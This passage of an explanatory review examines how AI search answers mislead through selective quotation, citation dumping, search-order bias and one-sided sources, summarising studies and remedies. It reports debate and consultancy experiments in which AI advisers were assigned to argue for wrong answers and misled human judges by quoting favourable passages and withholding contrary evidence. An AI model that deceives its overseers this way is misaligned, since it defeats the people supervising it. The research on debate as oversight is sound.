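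The result was different when GPT-4 was the adviser. Judges were correct 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 gave judges less than half as much new quotation per round as the human advisers did, and it often repeated itself. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges noticed its clumsy lies, or got it to produce good arguments for the other side. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so this result is weak evidence of how well current models could mislead.

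In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the AI adviser more persuasive. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Software labeled a quotation as verified if it exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization.

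Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of these consultancies, and they did worse when the adviser argued for the wrong answer. About half of the advisers did so, so the judges' error rate with those advisers must have been between 22% and roughly 44%. The 40% that human advisers achieved in the earlier study falls within that range.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why judges had gone wrong. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser with the wrong answer. These advisers often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but often didn't get any. They then had no good way to interpret its absence, because an adviser with the right answer may have none to give. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of their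 mistaken consultancies.

Khan and colleagues surveyed the judges partway through the project, and 81% of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. Judges accepted a wrong answer without any plausible evidence in only 14% of the mistaken consultancies, so they were not simply ignoring the evidence.

However, the software verified only the quotations, not the argument around them. An adviser could quote a sentence exactly and then lie about what happened next in the story. These error rates show that people can be misled even when they know every quotation is real, but they don't measure how well true statements mislead people on their own.

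A further experiment suggests that the argument caused much of the judge's error. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. This is encouraging, but it may depend on the material. The stories contained many sentences that could make the wrong answer seem true, but they often also contained one that clearly showed the right answer, whereas no single trial of the supplement could settle the question.

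### Debate as a remedy

Menick and colleagues suggested that a second AI agent could look for quotations against the first agent's claim. This is a form of debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two advisers with the same access to the evidence argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. If one quotes trials A, B and C, the other can quote trials D to J. The judge doesn't have to know what one adviser left out, because the other has a reason to point it out.

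When people debated over the science-fiction stories, judges were correct 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancies. Judges in debates did better even though they saw less verified text, with debaters quoting an average of 3.5% of the story and consultants 5.8%. This was apparently because someone had a reason to challenge how the other side used the text. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, about half the rate in consultancies.

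Debate may also work better than consultancy when models are persuasive. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments for consultants, AI judges became less accurate, because the selection helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. The same kind of selection made AI judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the side with the right answer more.

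But debate fails if the honest side doesn't find the right evidence. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, the debater with the correct answer had chosen quotations poorly, often leaving out a passage that would have settled the question. In 26% of the mistaken debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, similar to GopherCite's difficulty with Red Bull. Judges can also stop too soon. In the earlier study, a quarter of the mistaken debates had ended after one round, before either side could reply.

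Debate may not help judges when the debaters are weak. With GPT-4 on both sides, Michael and colleagues found that judges were correct in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. Debate also needs reliable quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the side with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell.

#### A test on COVID-19 claims

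Judges had no reason to care how questions about obscure science-fiction stories were answered. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tried a harder subject, COVID-19, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones, and asked them to judge whether factual claims about it were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks do. The participants gave an initial answer, spent three rounds with either one GPT-4o adviser or two opposing ones, and then answered again. The advisers cited relevant sources.

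Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy's overall effect was small because accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer but fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. These figures come from combining results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who started with the right answer and then met an adviser arguing against it kept that answer only 49% of the time.

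The table compares human judges' accuracy in the three studies. Some figures are estimates from the overall results, and the studies used different questions and people, so it is safer to compare figures within a row than between rows.

| Study and advisers | Single adviser with the right answer | Single adviser with the wrong answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | about 88% (estimate) | 60% | 84% |
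| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 78–100% (estimate) | 56–78% (estimate) | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 84% | 37% | 70% |

In the COVID-19 study, final accuracy among people with mainstream views was 15.2 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among skeptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Debate did raise skeptics' accuracy, from 62% to 69%, but consultancy also helped them somewhat, while it made people with mainstream views less accurate.

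All three studies also assigned the single adviser to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. This makes the comparison with debate fair, because one side of a debate is always wrong, but a good AI system should be right much more often. In the COVID-19 study, a single adviser would have matched debate's 70% accuracy if it had argued for the right answer about 70% of the time, assuming participants reacted the same way. With a more reliable adviser, participants would have been more accurate than with debate.

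A debate over every search could therefore make readers less accurate overall, even if it protected them from some misleading answers. Debate would be more useful when the evidence really is mixed, or when a system is likely to quote only one side. An opponent could also search for contrary evidence before the reader sees the answer, so the system could include trials D to J from the start. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

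## Do more citations make an answer more convincing?

The advisers in those experiments misled judges by choosing which passages to quote. Citation dumping misleads through the number of references, as in the thirty-link version of the supplement answer. Readers may take a long list as a sign of careful research. They may also give up on checking it, because each link adds work.

### What thirty links cost the reader

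If a reader needs five minutes to open a link, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, checking three links takes 15 minutes and checking thirty takes two and a half hours. Few people would spend that long on a question about a sleep supplement, so a reader might open only three of the thirty, chosen at random. If only three of the thirty lead to trial reports, that reader has a 72% chance of opening none of them. The same 15 minutes would be enough to check every link in the shorter list.

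A reader who checked all thirty links still wouldn't find trials D to J, which neither version mentions. The extra links don't make those trials any harder to find than they were with three links, but they make the favorable evidence look larger than it is.

Links can multiply this way without anyone padding a list on purpose. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu et al., 2026) describes a short letter from 1980 stating that addiction was rare among hospital patients with no history of it. Later papers have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients. An answer that cited twenty of these papers would look much better supported than one that cited the letter alone. A reader who opened several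 would find that they agreed, though they all relied on the same letter.

The number of citations seems to explain only part of the time it takes to check an answer. Worledge and colleagues timed people as they judged whether citations supported a sentence. When GPT-4 wrote an answer and software added the citations afterward, each sentence took about three times as long to check as one built from quotations. Those sentences also had more citations, 3.1 on average compared with 1.2. But sentences from Google's Gemini also took longer to check than the quotations, even though it gave only one citation per cited sentence.

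### What people preferred in Search Arena

People seem to favor long lists of citations, even though the number of citations is a poor guide to their quality. Seo and colleagues found that as answers included more citations, the share of citations that distorted their source fell from 35% to 28%, but the share that came from unsuitable types of source rose from 22% to 31%.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *Search Arena*. They ran a public website for comparing AI systems that search the web. A visitor typed in any question, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side and could vote for the better one. In seven weeks the site collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes, covering 13 models.

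The researchers analyzed the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from their head-to-head results. It gives each competitor a strength and turns the difference between two strengths into a chance of winning. Miroyan and colleagues added differences between the two answers, such as how many sources each cited. In the usual form of the model,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + βd)),

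where s is the difference in strength between the two AI models, d is the scaled difference in citations, and β shows how strongly citations go with winning. They estimated β at 0.209. For two equally strong models, one extra unit of d would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

The researchers tested whether the content of the citations mattered, using roughly 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request. A language model split the answers into claims, compared each claim with the text of the page it cited, and labeled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting and irrelevant citations were associated with winning to almost the same degree (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant relationship with the votes.

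Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users, which is worrying partly because developers train models on preferences like these. But the researchers stress that their analysis is correlational. Longer answers also won more often (coefficient 0.334), and an answer with more citations may also be longer or more thorough. The number of citations was not decisive, since reasoning models did best overall while citing fewer sources than similar models without reasoning.

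### One citation against five

An experiment can avoid this problem by varying the citations without changing the answers. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Each person asked ten questions of their own choosing, and ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Some people saw valid citations, which were the top search results for the answer's text, and others saw random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

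Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was significantly higher in both groups with citations than in the group without, but those two groups did not differ significantly from each other. In a regression that controlled for age, education and other characteristics, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27 points, about two-thirds of that gain.

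These differences are small, and the evidence for them is probably weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The main test treated 3,040 ratings as independent, but each person gave about ten of them, and someone who trusts chatbots will tend to give high ratings every time.

The researchers counted a citation as checked when someone moved the mouse over it, which displayed its web address. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%, and those answers tended to get lower trust ratings. Doubtful people may have been more likely to check, or what they saw may have made them doubtful. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. But they didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

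Of the people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once during the session by hovering over a citation number, compared with 25% of those who saw one. But hovering takes a second and shows only an address, and people are more likely to hover by accident when there are five numbers instead of one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether people will read thirty pages to check a citation.

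### Why the two studies might differ

Search Arena's visitors could see which of two answers had more citations. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, no participant saw both one citation and five, so none could compare them. Those participants also reported how much they trusted the answers, while Search Arena's voters chose the answer they liked better, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with trust.

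The findings on bad citations may differ because the citations in the experiment were worse than those in Search Arena. The experiment's random links came from other people's questions, and readers could sometimes tell this from the address. In Search Arena, the "irrelevant" citations included pages on related topics and pages that differed only subtly from the claim. A reader would have to open such a page to notice the problem.

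Expertise could also matter. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of trust in RAG answers, participants' comments suggested that their background knowledge strongly shaped their decisions. Someone who already knows the answer has less use for another citation. But the two studies didn't measure how much people knew about their questions, so this is a guess.

The number of citations may also matter only when they are conspicuous. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people questioned a chatbot and wrote a short essay on a controversial policy. Some saw no sources, and the others saw them in one of four displays. Credibility ratings rose with the number of citations when a sidebar showed each source's title and an excerpt beside the text, but did not rise significantly in the other displays. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, five citations appeared only as five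 small numbers. But He and Liu did not randomly assign the number of citations, and this was one of many relationships they tested.

It is also possible that five citations are slightly more convincing than one and that Ding and colleagues missed the difference. Their results are compatible with an advantage of about a quarter of a point, even before allowing for repeated ratings by the same people. The two studies don't settle whether extra links by themselves cause people to prefer an answer, because neither tested this directly by showing people the same answer with, for example, three links and thirty.

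### How often people open the links

In ordinary use, people rarely check an answer's sources, so a long list of weak ones poses less risk to its credibility than it would if most people checked. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary on only about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. Many of those searches may have been too trivial to need checking.

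People check citations somewhat more often when they are asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is very small, but the researchers had given the students a reason to check.

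Experts also check citations selectively. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 academic peer reviewers and surveyed 203 more. The interviewees said they checked only some citations, because they lacked time, didn't know the field, or considered checking to be the author's job. One said that a paper might have a hundred citations, of which three to five really mattered. An expert can often guess which ones those are, but someone asking about an unfamiliar supplement probably can't.

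People do look at evidence when there is little of it and it is easy to reach. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a study in which people decided whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Two passages of evidence were one click away, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Checking was their whole task, so motivation partly explains the contrast with Google searches.

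People differ greatly in whether they check a chatbot's answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong half the time and recorded which websites they visited. Some checked regardless of the answer and others never did. Consulting another AI system predicted more accurate answers, but ordinary web searching did not.

### Displays that make checking easier

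Participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested showing relevant excerpts from sources next to the answer, so they wouldn't have to search for the right passage. He and Liu's experiments show that such displays get attention. In the 2025 study, people hovered over source cards about 24 times when the cards were in a sidebar, compared with about 4 times when they had to expand a list. In every display, people averaged less than one click each.

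That attention may not make readers more critical. Compared with showing no sources, only the sidebar significantly increased people's agreement with the position they were writing about. An excerpt chosen to support a claim could easily persuade someone who never opens the page.

A later experiment, reported in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), was more encouraging. The 372 participants wrote similar essays and saw an average of about 26 citations while writing. An AI system then scored the essays for critical thinking. As the number of citations increased, scores rose for people using the sidebar but stayed flat or fell for those using the other displays. When there were few citations, people using the sidebar scored lower than those using the expandable list. The sidebar seems to help mainly when there are many citations to keep track of.

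The most promising design shows disagreement as well as support. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a display that splits a sentence into claims and counts the excerpts that support or contradict each one. The display draws on every source cited in the answer, so a paper cited for one sentence can be counted as contradicting another. It also separates sources that provide evidence from those that only cite it, which would help with cases like the opioid letter.

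Fifteen graduate and medical students used this display for one claim and a tool for questioning the papers for another, then rewrote each claim from memory. An expert who didn't know which tool they had used graded the rewritten claims 4.0 on average with the display and 2.9 with the other tool. But the display can show contrary evidence only if the cited sources contain it. For the supplement answer, it would show support from trials A, B and C and no contradictions, unless one of their reports mentioned the other trials. That might make the answer more convincing than thirty plain links would.

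### When an answer needs many citations

Many citations are useful when each one adds support that the others don't. Worledge and colleagues propose a strict test, under which removing any one source should leave the claim without full support. The press releases about trial A fail it, because the trial's report already supports the claim. A claim that combines facts from several documents may need all of them.

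The test is too strict for some purposes. If a claim is disputed, a second independent study is worth citing even though the first supports the sentence on its own. A researcher starting a project may want a long reading list. In both cases, it helps to explain why the extra sources are included and to group those that repeat the same finding.

A fair answer about the supplement would probably cite all ten trials and sum up their results in a sentence. Checking the citations at five minutes each would take 50 minutes, more than three times as long as checking the links in the misleading version. But a reader of the fair answer would know how the results were divided without opening any of the citations.

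## How does an AI search end with one-sided sources?

An AI system can cite only the sources it finds, and what it reads early in a search affects what it looks for next. As a result, the search can keep missing the same side of the evidence without anyone intending it.

### How early finds steer a search

Xiao and colleagues treat a research agent's search as a feedback loop, in which what the agent has already read can affect its next query, which document it opens and when it decides to stop. Suppose the agent reads that people in trial A fell asleep faster. It might then search for "supplement fall asleep faster", find trials B and C, and stop because three trials agree. Similarly, if a pollster asked each voter to suggest the next person to interview, extra interviews would help less than expected because friends tend to vote alike.

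Agents also base searches on their own hypotheses. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of agents that answer hard questions by browsing, most queries came from these hypotheses rather than from leads in the documents the agents had found. Even when a search returned evidence for the right answer, each of the four models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The order of search results alone can change an answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked ten models questions about fictional worlds, so that the models couldn't rely on memory. The first page of results always had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. The models had a combined limit of three searches and document openings. In nine models, ranking the wrong document above the right one raised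 the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Missing responses made the result for the tenth, Claude Fable 5, unclear. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

So order seems to matter much more when a model has to choose what to read, although the two tasks also differed in other ways. The documents were only about 17 words long, and a deep research agent normally gets far more than three moves.

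When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 runs and gave the wrong answer in none of them. In the 142 runs where it didn't open the right document, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax M2.5, by contrast, gave the wrong answer in 66% of runs even after opening the right document, so getting it to open more documents would probably help less than it would with Claude Opus 5.

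An unproductive start can also make an agent less likely to switch to a better approach. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a record of ten steps that had led nowhere, and others an equally long neutral record. The unproductive record made Qwen3-Next 63.5 points less likely to switch. In the other eight models tested, the effect ranged from zero to about 17 points.

When documents conflict, a model may also take its answer from the one that best matches the question. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of web pages with opposite answers to a question. Adding a line at the top of a page saying it was about the question made models take their answer from that page considerably more often, but adding scientific references did not. These models were from 2023, and newer ones may evaluate sources better. If they don't, a model could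 take its answer from a seller's page titled "Does this supplement improve sleep?" rather than from the report of trial D.

### What the documents support and what the agent reads

To measure how far a search has strayed, an auditor needs to know what the agent could have read. Xiao and colleagues fix a candidate pool of N documents and give each document a score Y, from −1 to 1, for the direction of its evidence. Their target is the average over the whole pool:

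θ* = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

They compare this target with the "Opened Mean", which is the average over only the documents the agent read. They also search the same pool twice, once with supporting documents ranked first and once with opposing documents ranked first. The absolute difference between the estimates from these two searches is the "ranking sensitivity", which would be zero if the order of results made no difference.

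The supplement trials are scored as before (1 for a benefit, 0 for no effect, −1 for harm). Suppose the agent stops after reading the first four in the list.

| Trials read | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | three 1s, six 0s, one −1 | 0.2 |
| Favorable first (A, B, C, D) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| Unfavorable first (J, D, E, F) | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25 |

The ranking sensitivity is 1.0, half the width of the scale. Changing only the order of the list could change the agent's report from good evidence of a benefit to slight evidence of harm, and every citation would be accurate in both reports.

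### Correcting for the documents an agent missed

Xiao and colleagues propose a way to estimate the pool's average from a biased search. It starts with a prediction of every document's score, made before the search begins. When the agent opens a document, the method compares the actual score with the prediction and uses the error to adjust the estimate. Errors count for more when the agent was unlikely to open that document, because such a document has to stand in for others that the agent would usually miss. Before any further adjustment, the formula is:

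estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N pₜ sₜ)

Here m̄ is the average prediction for the whole pool, and K is the maximum number of rounds. The sum runs over the rounds that took place. Yₜ is the actual score of the document opened in round t, mₜ is its predicted score, and pₜ is the probability that the agent would choose it. sₜ is the probability that the search would reach round t.

Suppose an agent opens only one of the ten supplement trials, with a 24% chance of opening each of A, B and C and a 4% chance of opening each of the others. Over many searches, the average score it reads will be 0.68. Suppose also that the predicted score for every trial is 0. If the agent opens A, B or C, the corrected estimate is 1 / (10 × 0.24), or about 0.42. If it opens J, the estimate is −1 / (10 × 0.04), or −2.5. If it opens any other trial, the estimate is 0. Over many searches, these estimates average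 0.2, which is the true average score of the ten trials.

Any single estimate can still be badly wrong, and −2.5 is outside the scale. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep only part of the correction, a little over half in their main medical test, and limit the result to between −1 and 1. This makes the estimates vary less but brings back some bias.

#### How well the correction worked

The medical test used 200 questions from systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies in total. Two fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each searched for four rounds. The correction reduced the average error by 9.2%, from 0.174 to 0.158, compared with averaging the studies the models read. Ranking sensitivity fell by 39.4%.

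The researchers also tested Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, on 36 debatable claims. They left its planning and writing alone but had it search a fixed set of documents. Each pair of searches began with the same query and differed only in whether supporting or opposing documents ranked first. By the fourth round, the two searches were using different queries in 63.9% of pairs and had opened a different series of documents in 75%, so the early results influenced the rest of the search.

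On these claims, the correction reduced the error by 60.1%, from 0.573 to 0.229, and ranking sensitivity by 87.2%. It also reduced the share of searches in which the estimate pointed in the wrong direction from 49% to 31%. These figures cover the first two documents the agent opened in each search.

Most of the gain in accuracy probably came from the predictions. Using them without anything the agent read gave an error of 0.240, almost as low as the full method's. On the medical questions, however, the predictions alone did worse than averaging the studies the agent read.

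Xiao and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one that pulls every estimate toward a fixed prediction. When the two methods had equal error, theirs was less sensitive to ranking in 10 of 28 comparisons and not detectably different in the other 18. When they matched the methods on sensitivity, theirs had the larger error in 10 comparisons and the smaller error in three. The correction can make conclusions depend less on how results are ranked, but there is less evidence that it makes them more accurate than a simple adjustment would.

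#### What an auditor would need to know

The method needs a complete list of the documents, which nobody has for the open web. It also needs the probability of each choice the agent made, which the developer has to record during the search. An outsider who sees only the finished report can't use it.

These tests gave every document equal weight. A trial with 30 participants would count as much as one with 3,000, and ten press releases about a single trial would count as ten documents. An auditor could choose other weights beforehand, but people might disagree about them.

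If an agent had no chance of reading some documents, the method gives a range instead of one number. Suppose the search engine always lists trials A to D first and the agent always stops after reading four. The other six trials might all have found harm or all have found a benefit, so the average for the ten could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.9. That range is too wide to be very informative about the average, but it shows how little the search established.

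The correction also doesn't show why a search went wrong. To find out, Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 more searches in which documents were picked either by the agent or at random, and the search ended either when the agent chose or at a fixed limit. When they repeated a question, letting the agent pick documents had a moderately consistent effect, about 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfectly consistent, compared with only about 0.10 for letting it decide when to stop. Developers may therefore do better to target how an agent chooses documents than when it stops.

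### One-sided answers from commercial systems

Those experiments used fixed sets of documents. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead examined the answers that commercial systems gave when they searched the web. It turned complaints that people had made in an earlier usability study, *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), into eight automatic measures. These cover an answer's balance, confidence and relevance, how it uses its sources, and whether its citations are accurate and complete.

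In August 2025 the researchers asked nine systems 303 questions. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied 135 of them. The other 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of controversial issues. A language model split each answer into statements and labeled each statement in the debate answers as agreeing with the opinion in the question, disagreeing with it or neutral. A debate answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement that agreed and one that disagreed.

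The table shows the share of answers to debate questions that were one-sided, and the citation accuracy, which is the share of citations whose source supported the statement. Other researchers call citation accuracy "citation precision".

| System | Sources listed per answer | One-sided answers | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 54.7% | 79.1% |
| You.com deep research | 57.2 | 63.1% | 72.3% |
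| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 63.1% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 94.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 80.1% | 50.3% (40.3% in the paper's text) |
| GPT-5 with web search | 13.5 | 69.7% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary AI search (You.com, Bing Chat, Perplexity) | 3.4–4.0 | about 50% to over 83% | 40–68% |

GPT-5 deep research had the most accurate citations, yet more than half of its debate answers were one-sided. Copilot's citations were twice as accurate as those from GPT-5's ordinary web search, but its answers were one-sided more often. This comparison includes too few systems to show how citation accuracy and one-sidedness relate in general, but a developer who looked only at citation accuracy would have missed most of the problem with Copilot.

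Listing more sources did not reliably make answers less one-sided either. You.com's deep research listed more than seven times as many sources as Perplexity's, but the two had the same share of one-sided answers. About two-thirds of the sources You.com listed were never cited in the answer.

Readers could not rely on an overconfident tone to spot one-sided answers. Almost all of Copilot's debate answers were one-sided, but none of those were rated "strongly confident", the top rating. For the other deep research systems, between 6% and 20% of answers were both one-sided and strongly confident.

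When asked "why should we ban bottled water?", GPT-5 deep research produced a report mostly in favor of a ban. When asked why we should not ban it, the same system produced a report against a ban, citing a university where a ban led to 8.5% more plastic bottles in the waste because students bought other drinks. People who read only one of these reports could come away with opposite beliefs about the same evidence.

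However, both questions invited a one-sided answer, as did many others in the study. Someone who asks "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" may know that there is another side and want a list of reasons, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how many readers end up with a false belief. The measure was lenient in another respect, because an answer with twenty statements on one side and one on the other did not count as one-sided.

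A language model assigned the labels. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared the model's ratings with people's on confidence (correlation 0.72) and on whether a source supported a statement (0.62), but they don't report a similar check for the agree and disagree labels. The systems are also more than a year old, and newer ones may be more balanced.

The study can't show why Copilot's answer lacked sources for the other side. Copilot might never have found them, or it might have read them and left them out. Determining which happened would require a record of the search, which the researchers did not have.

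### Models that seldom cite to disagree

There is some evidence that models favor agreement even at the writing stage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers from 2025 natural language processing conferences and removed sentences that contained citations, one at a time. They gave six language models the sentences before and after each gap, along with details such as the paper's title and the section heading. The models had to write a replacement sentence that cited the same number of papers as the original.

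Another language model then labeled the human and AI sentences. A citation was "supporting" if the cited work backed up the paper's claims or approach. It was "contrasting" if the cited work disagreed with the paper or presented a rival method that the paper tried to improve on. The rest, including citations for background and definitions, were "mentioning".

Of the human citations, 19% were contrasting, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% of the six models' citations. When the original sentence was contrasting, the models wrote a contrasting one 34.6% to 50.6% of the time and a supporting one 12.5% to 31.1% of the time. They replaced a supporting sentence with a contrasting one in at most 7.6% of cases.

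One human-written paper, for example, cited work showing that language models fail to use "theory of mind", an understanding of what others think, when they make decisions. When GPT-5.1 filled in the citation, it chose a different paper as evidence that such abilities can emerge in language models. Both cited papers exist, but they would give readers opposite impressions of the research.

A model might write something neutral when the author's intended point is unclear. That could explain some of the missing criticism, but not why five of the six models also wrote more supporting citations than people did. The labeling model doesn't seem to be the cause either. Three people checked a small sample that included GPT-5.1's sentences, and by majority vote they found contrasting citations in 26% of the human sentences and 18% of the AI ones.

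The models in this test wrote from memory, so its results apply only partly to AI search. They often cited papers that the researchers could not match to a real publication, which is a different fault from citing real ones selectively. Scientists also need to show that their work is new, which gives them a reason to contrast it with other people's, so the human figure of 19% is not a standard for how critical an answer to a reader's question should be.

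Liu and colleagues ran one test with live web search, using GPT-5.1 and 599 gaps chosen so that a third of the human citations were contrasting. Contrasting citations made up 10.2% of GPT-5.1's citations with search and 10.9% without, so access to more sources made almost no difference. But the test covered only one model, writing one sentence at a time. A system given trials D to J and a direct question might do better.

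### Citation bias among scientists

AI systems search a literature that people have already cited selectively. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how this happened with a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers held that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in these patients' muscle fibers and damages them. Greenberg collected every statement about this in the English-language papers indexed by PubMed, the main database of medical research, and found 242 papers connected by 675 citations.

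Ten of the papers reported the original data. The four that supported the belief received 94% of the 214 citations to this group, and the six that weakened or contradicted it received 6%. Three of those six examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibers in 28. The other seven patients had five affected fibers or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands.

The bias did not seem to be against particular scientists. One laboratory produced all four popular papers and two of the neglected ones. Its members never cited one of their own unfavorable papers, although they cited other original data on β amyloid 104 times.

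Review articles made the imbalance worse. Greenberg counted the chains of citations linking one paper to another and found that 63% passed through a single review, and 95% through four reviews by the same research group. By 2007 there were 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones, though nobody had published a rebuttal of the critical data.

In the real network, the ten leading "authorities", or most influential papers, all favored the belief. Greenberg then simulated what would have happened if every paper that made the supportive claim had also acknowledged comparable critical evidence. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

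This is only one belief about one disease, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it suggests that an AI search agent that starts with the most cited review and follows its references could read dozens of papers and rarely find the contrary data. Xiao and colleagues' correction would not help if the auditor built the candidate pool the same way, because the pool would also lack the neglected papers.

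### Searching for rival answers

An agent could avoid some of this by looking into several possible answers before settling on one. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, built a system called HypoSearch to do this. They first studied ordinary agents and found that on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require a lot of browsing, about 78% of failures began with a poor choice of direction early in the search. On GAIA, a different set of tasks, the figure was about 6%, so the problem depends heavily on the kind of question.

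HypoSearch first decides whether a question has several plausible lines of inquiry. If it does, a model proposes up to five hypotheses and starts a separate search for each one. The searches don't have access to each other's results, so an early find in one can't steer the rest. Each search has a limited budget and returns a summary of the evidence it found, including contradictions and anything still uncertain. Another model compares the summaries, then either answers the question or proposes better hypotheses for another round.

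For the supplement, the hypotheses might be that it improves sleep, makes no difference or makes sleep worse. The search on the second would have a good chance of finding trials D to I, and the search on the third might find trial J.

On a small version of BrowseComp, HypoSearch raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, from 46.7% to 60%. Running an ordinary search five times and keeping the answer with the highest stated confidence reached 58.3%, so most of the gain may come from searching more. HypoSearch needed fewer searches and page visits than five ordinary runs, about 35% fewer with another model, Kimi-K25. On the small BrowseComp set, it still needed about 139 searches and page visits per question with that model, compared with 42 for a single ordinary run.

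None of these tests measured whether the agent read a balanced set of sources. A BrowseComp question has one correct answer, and a wrong candidate will usually fail to fit some of the clues. The supplement question has no such check, because trial A's result is real. The closest test was ResearchRubrics, which grades long research reports on how complete and well supported they are. HypoSearch improved scores there by 0.9 to 4.9 points over a single search. HypoSearch seems a promising way to find neglected evidence, but it still needs testing for that purpose.

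A less demanding method is to give the model a fixed number of documents from each side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested this on 210 controversial questions after adding true but one-sided documents to the collection the system searched. Their software picked two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, and told the model to avoid bias. This moved the average stance of the answers 0.106 to 0.350 closer to neutral on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers point out that choosing documents for their variety is not enough, because five documents can make very different arguments for the same side.

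A quota cannot supply evidence that the search never found, though, and it can create a false balance when most of the evidence points one way. The software would probably count trials that found no effect as opposing the claim that the supplement improves sleep, so the answer would present two trials for the claim and two against it, even though seven of the ten found no benefit. Quotas make more sense for political and ethical disputes than for questions that a count of the trials can largely settle.

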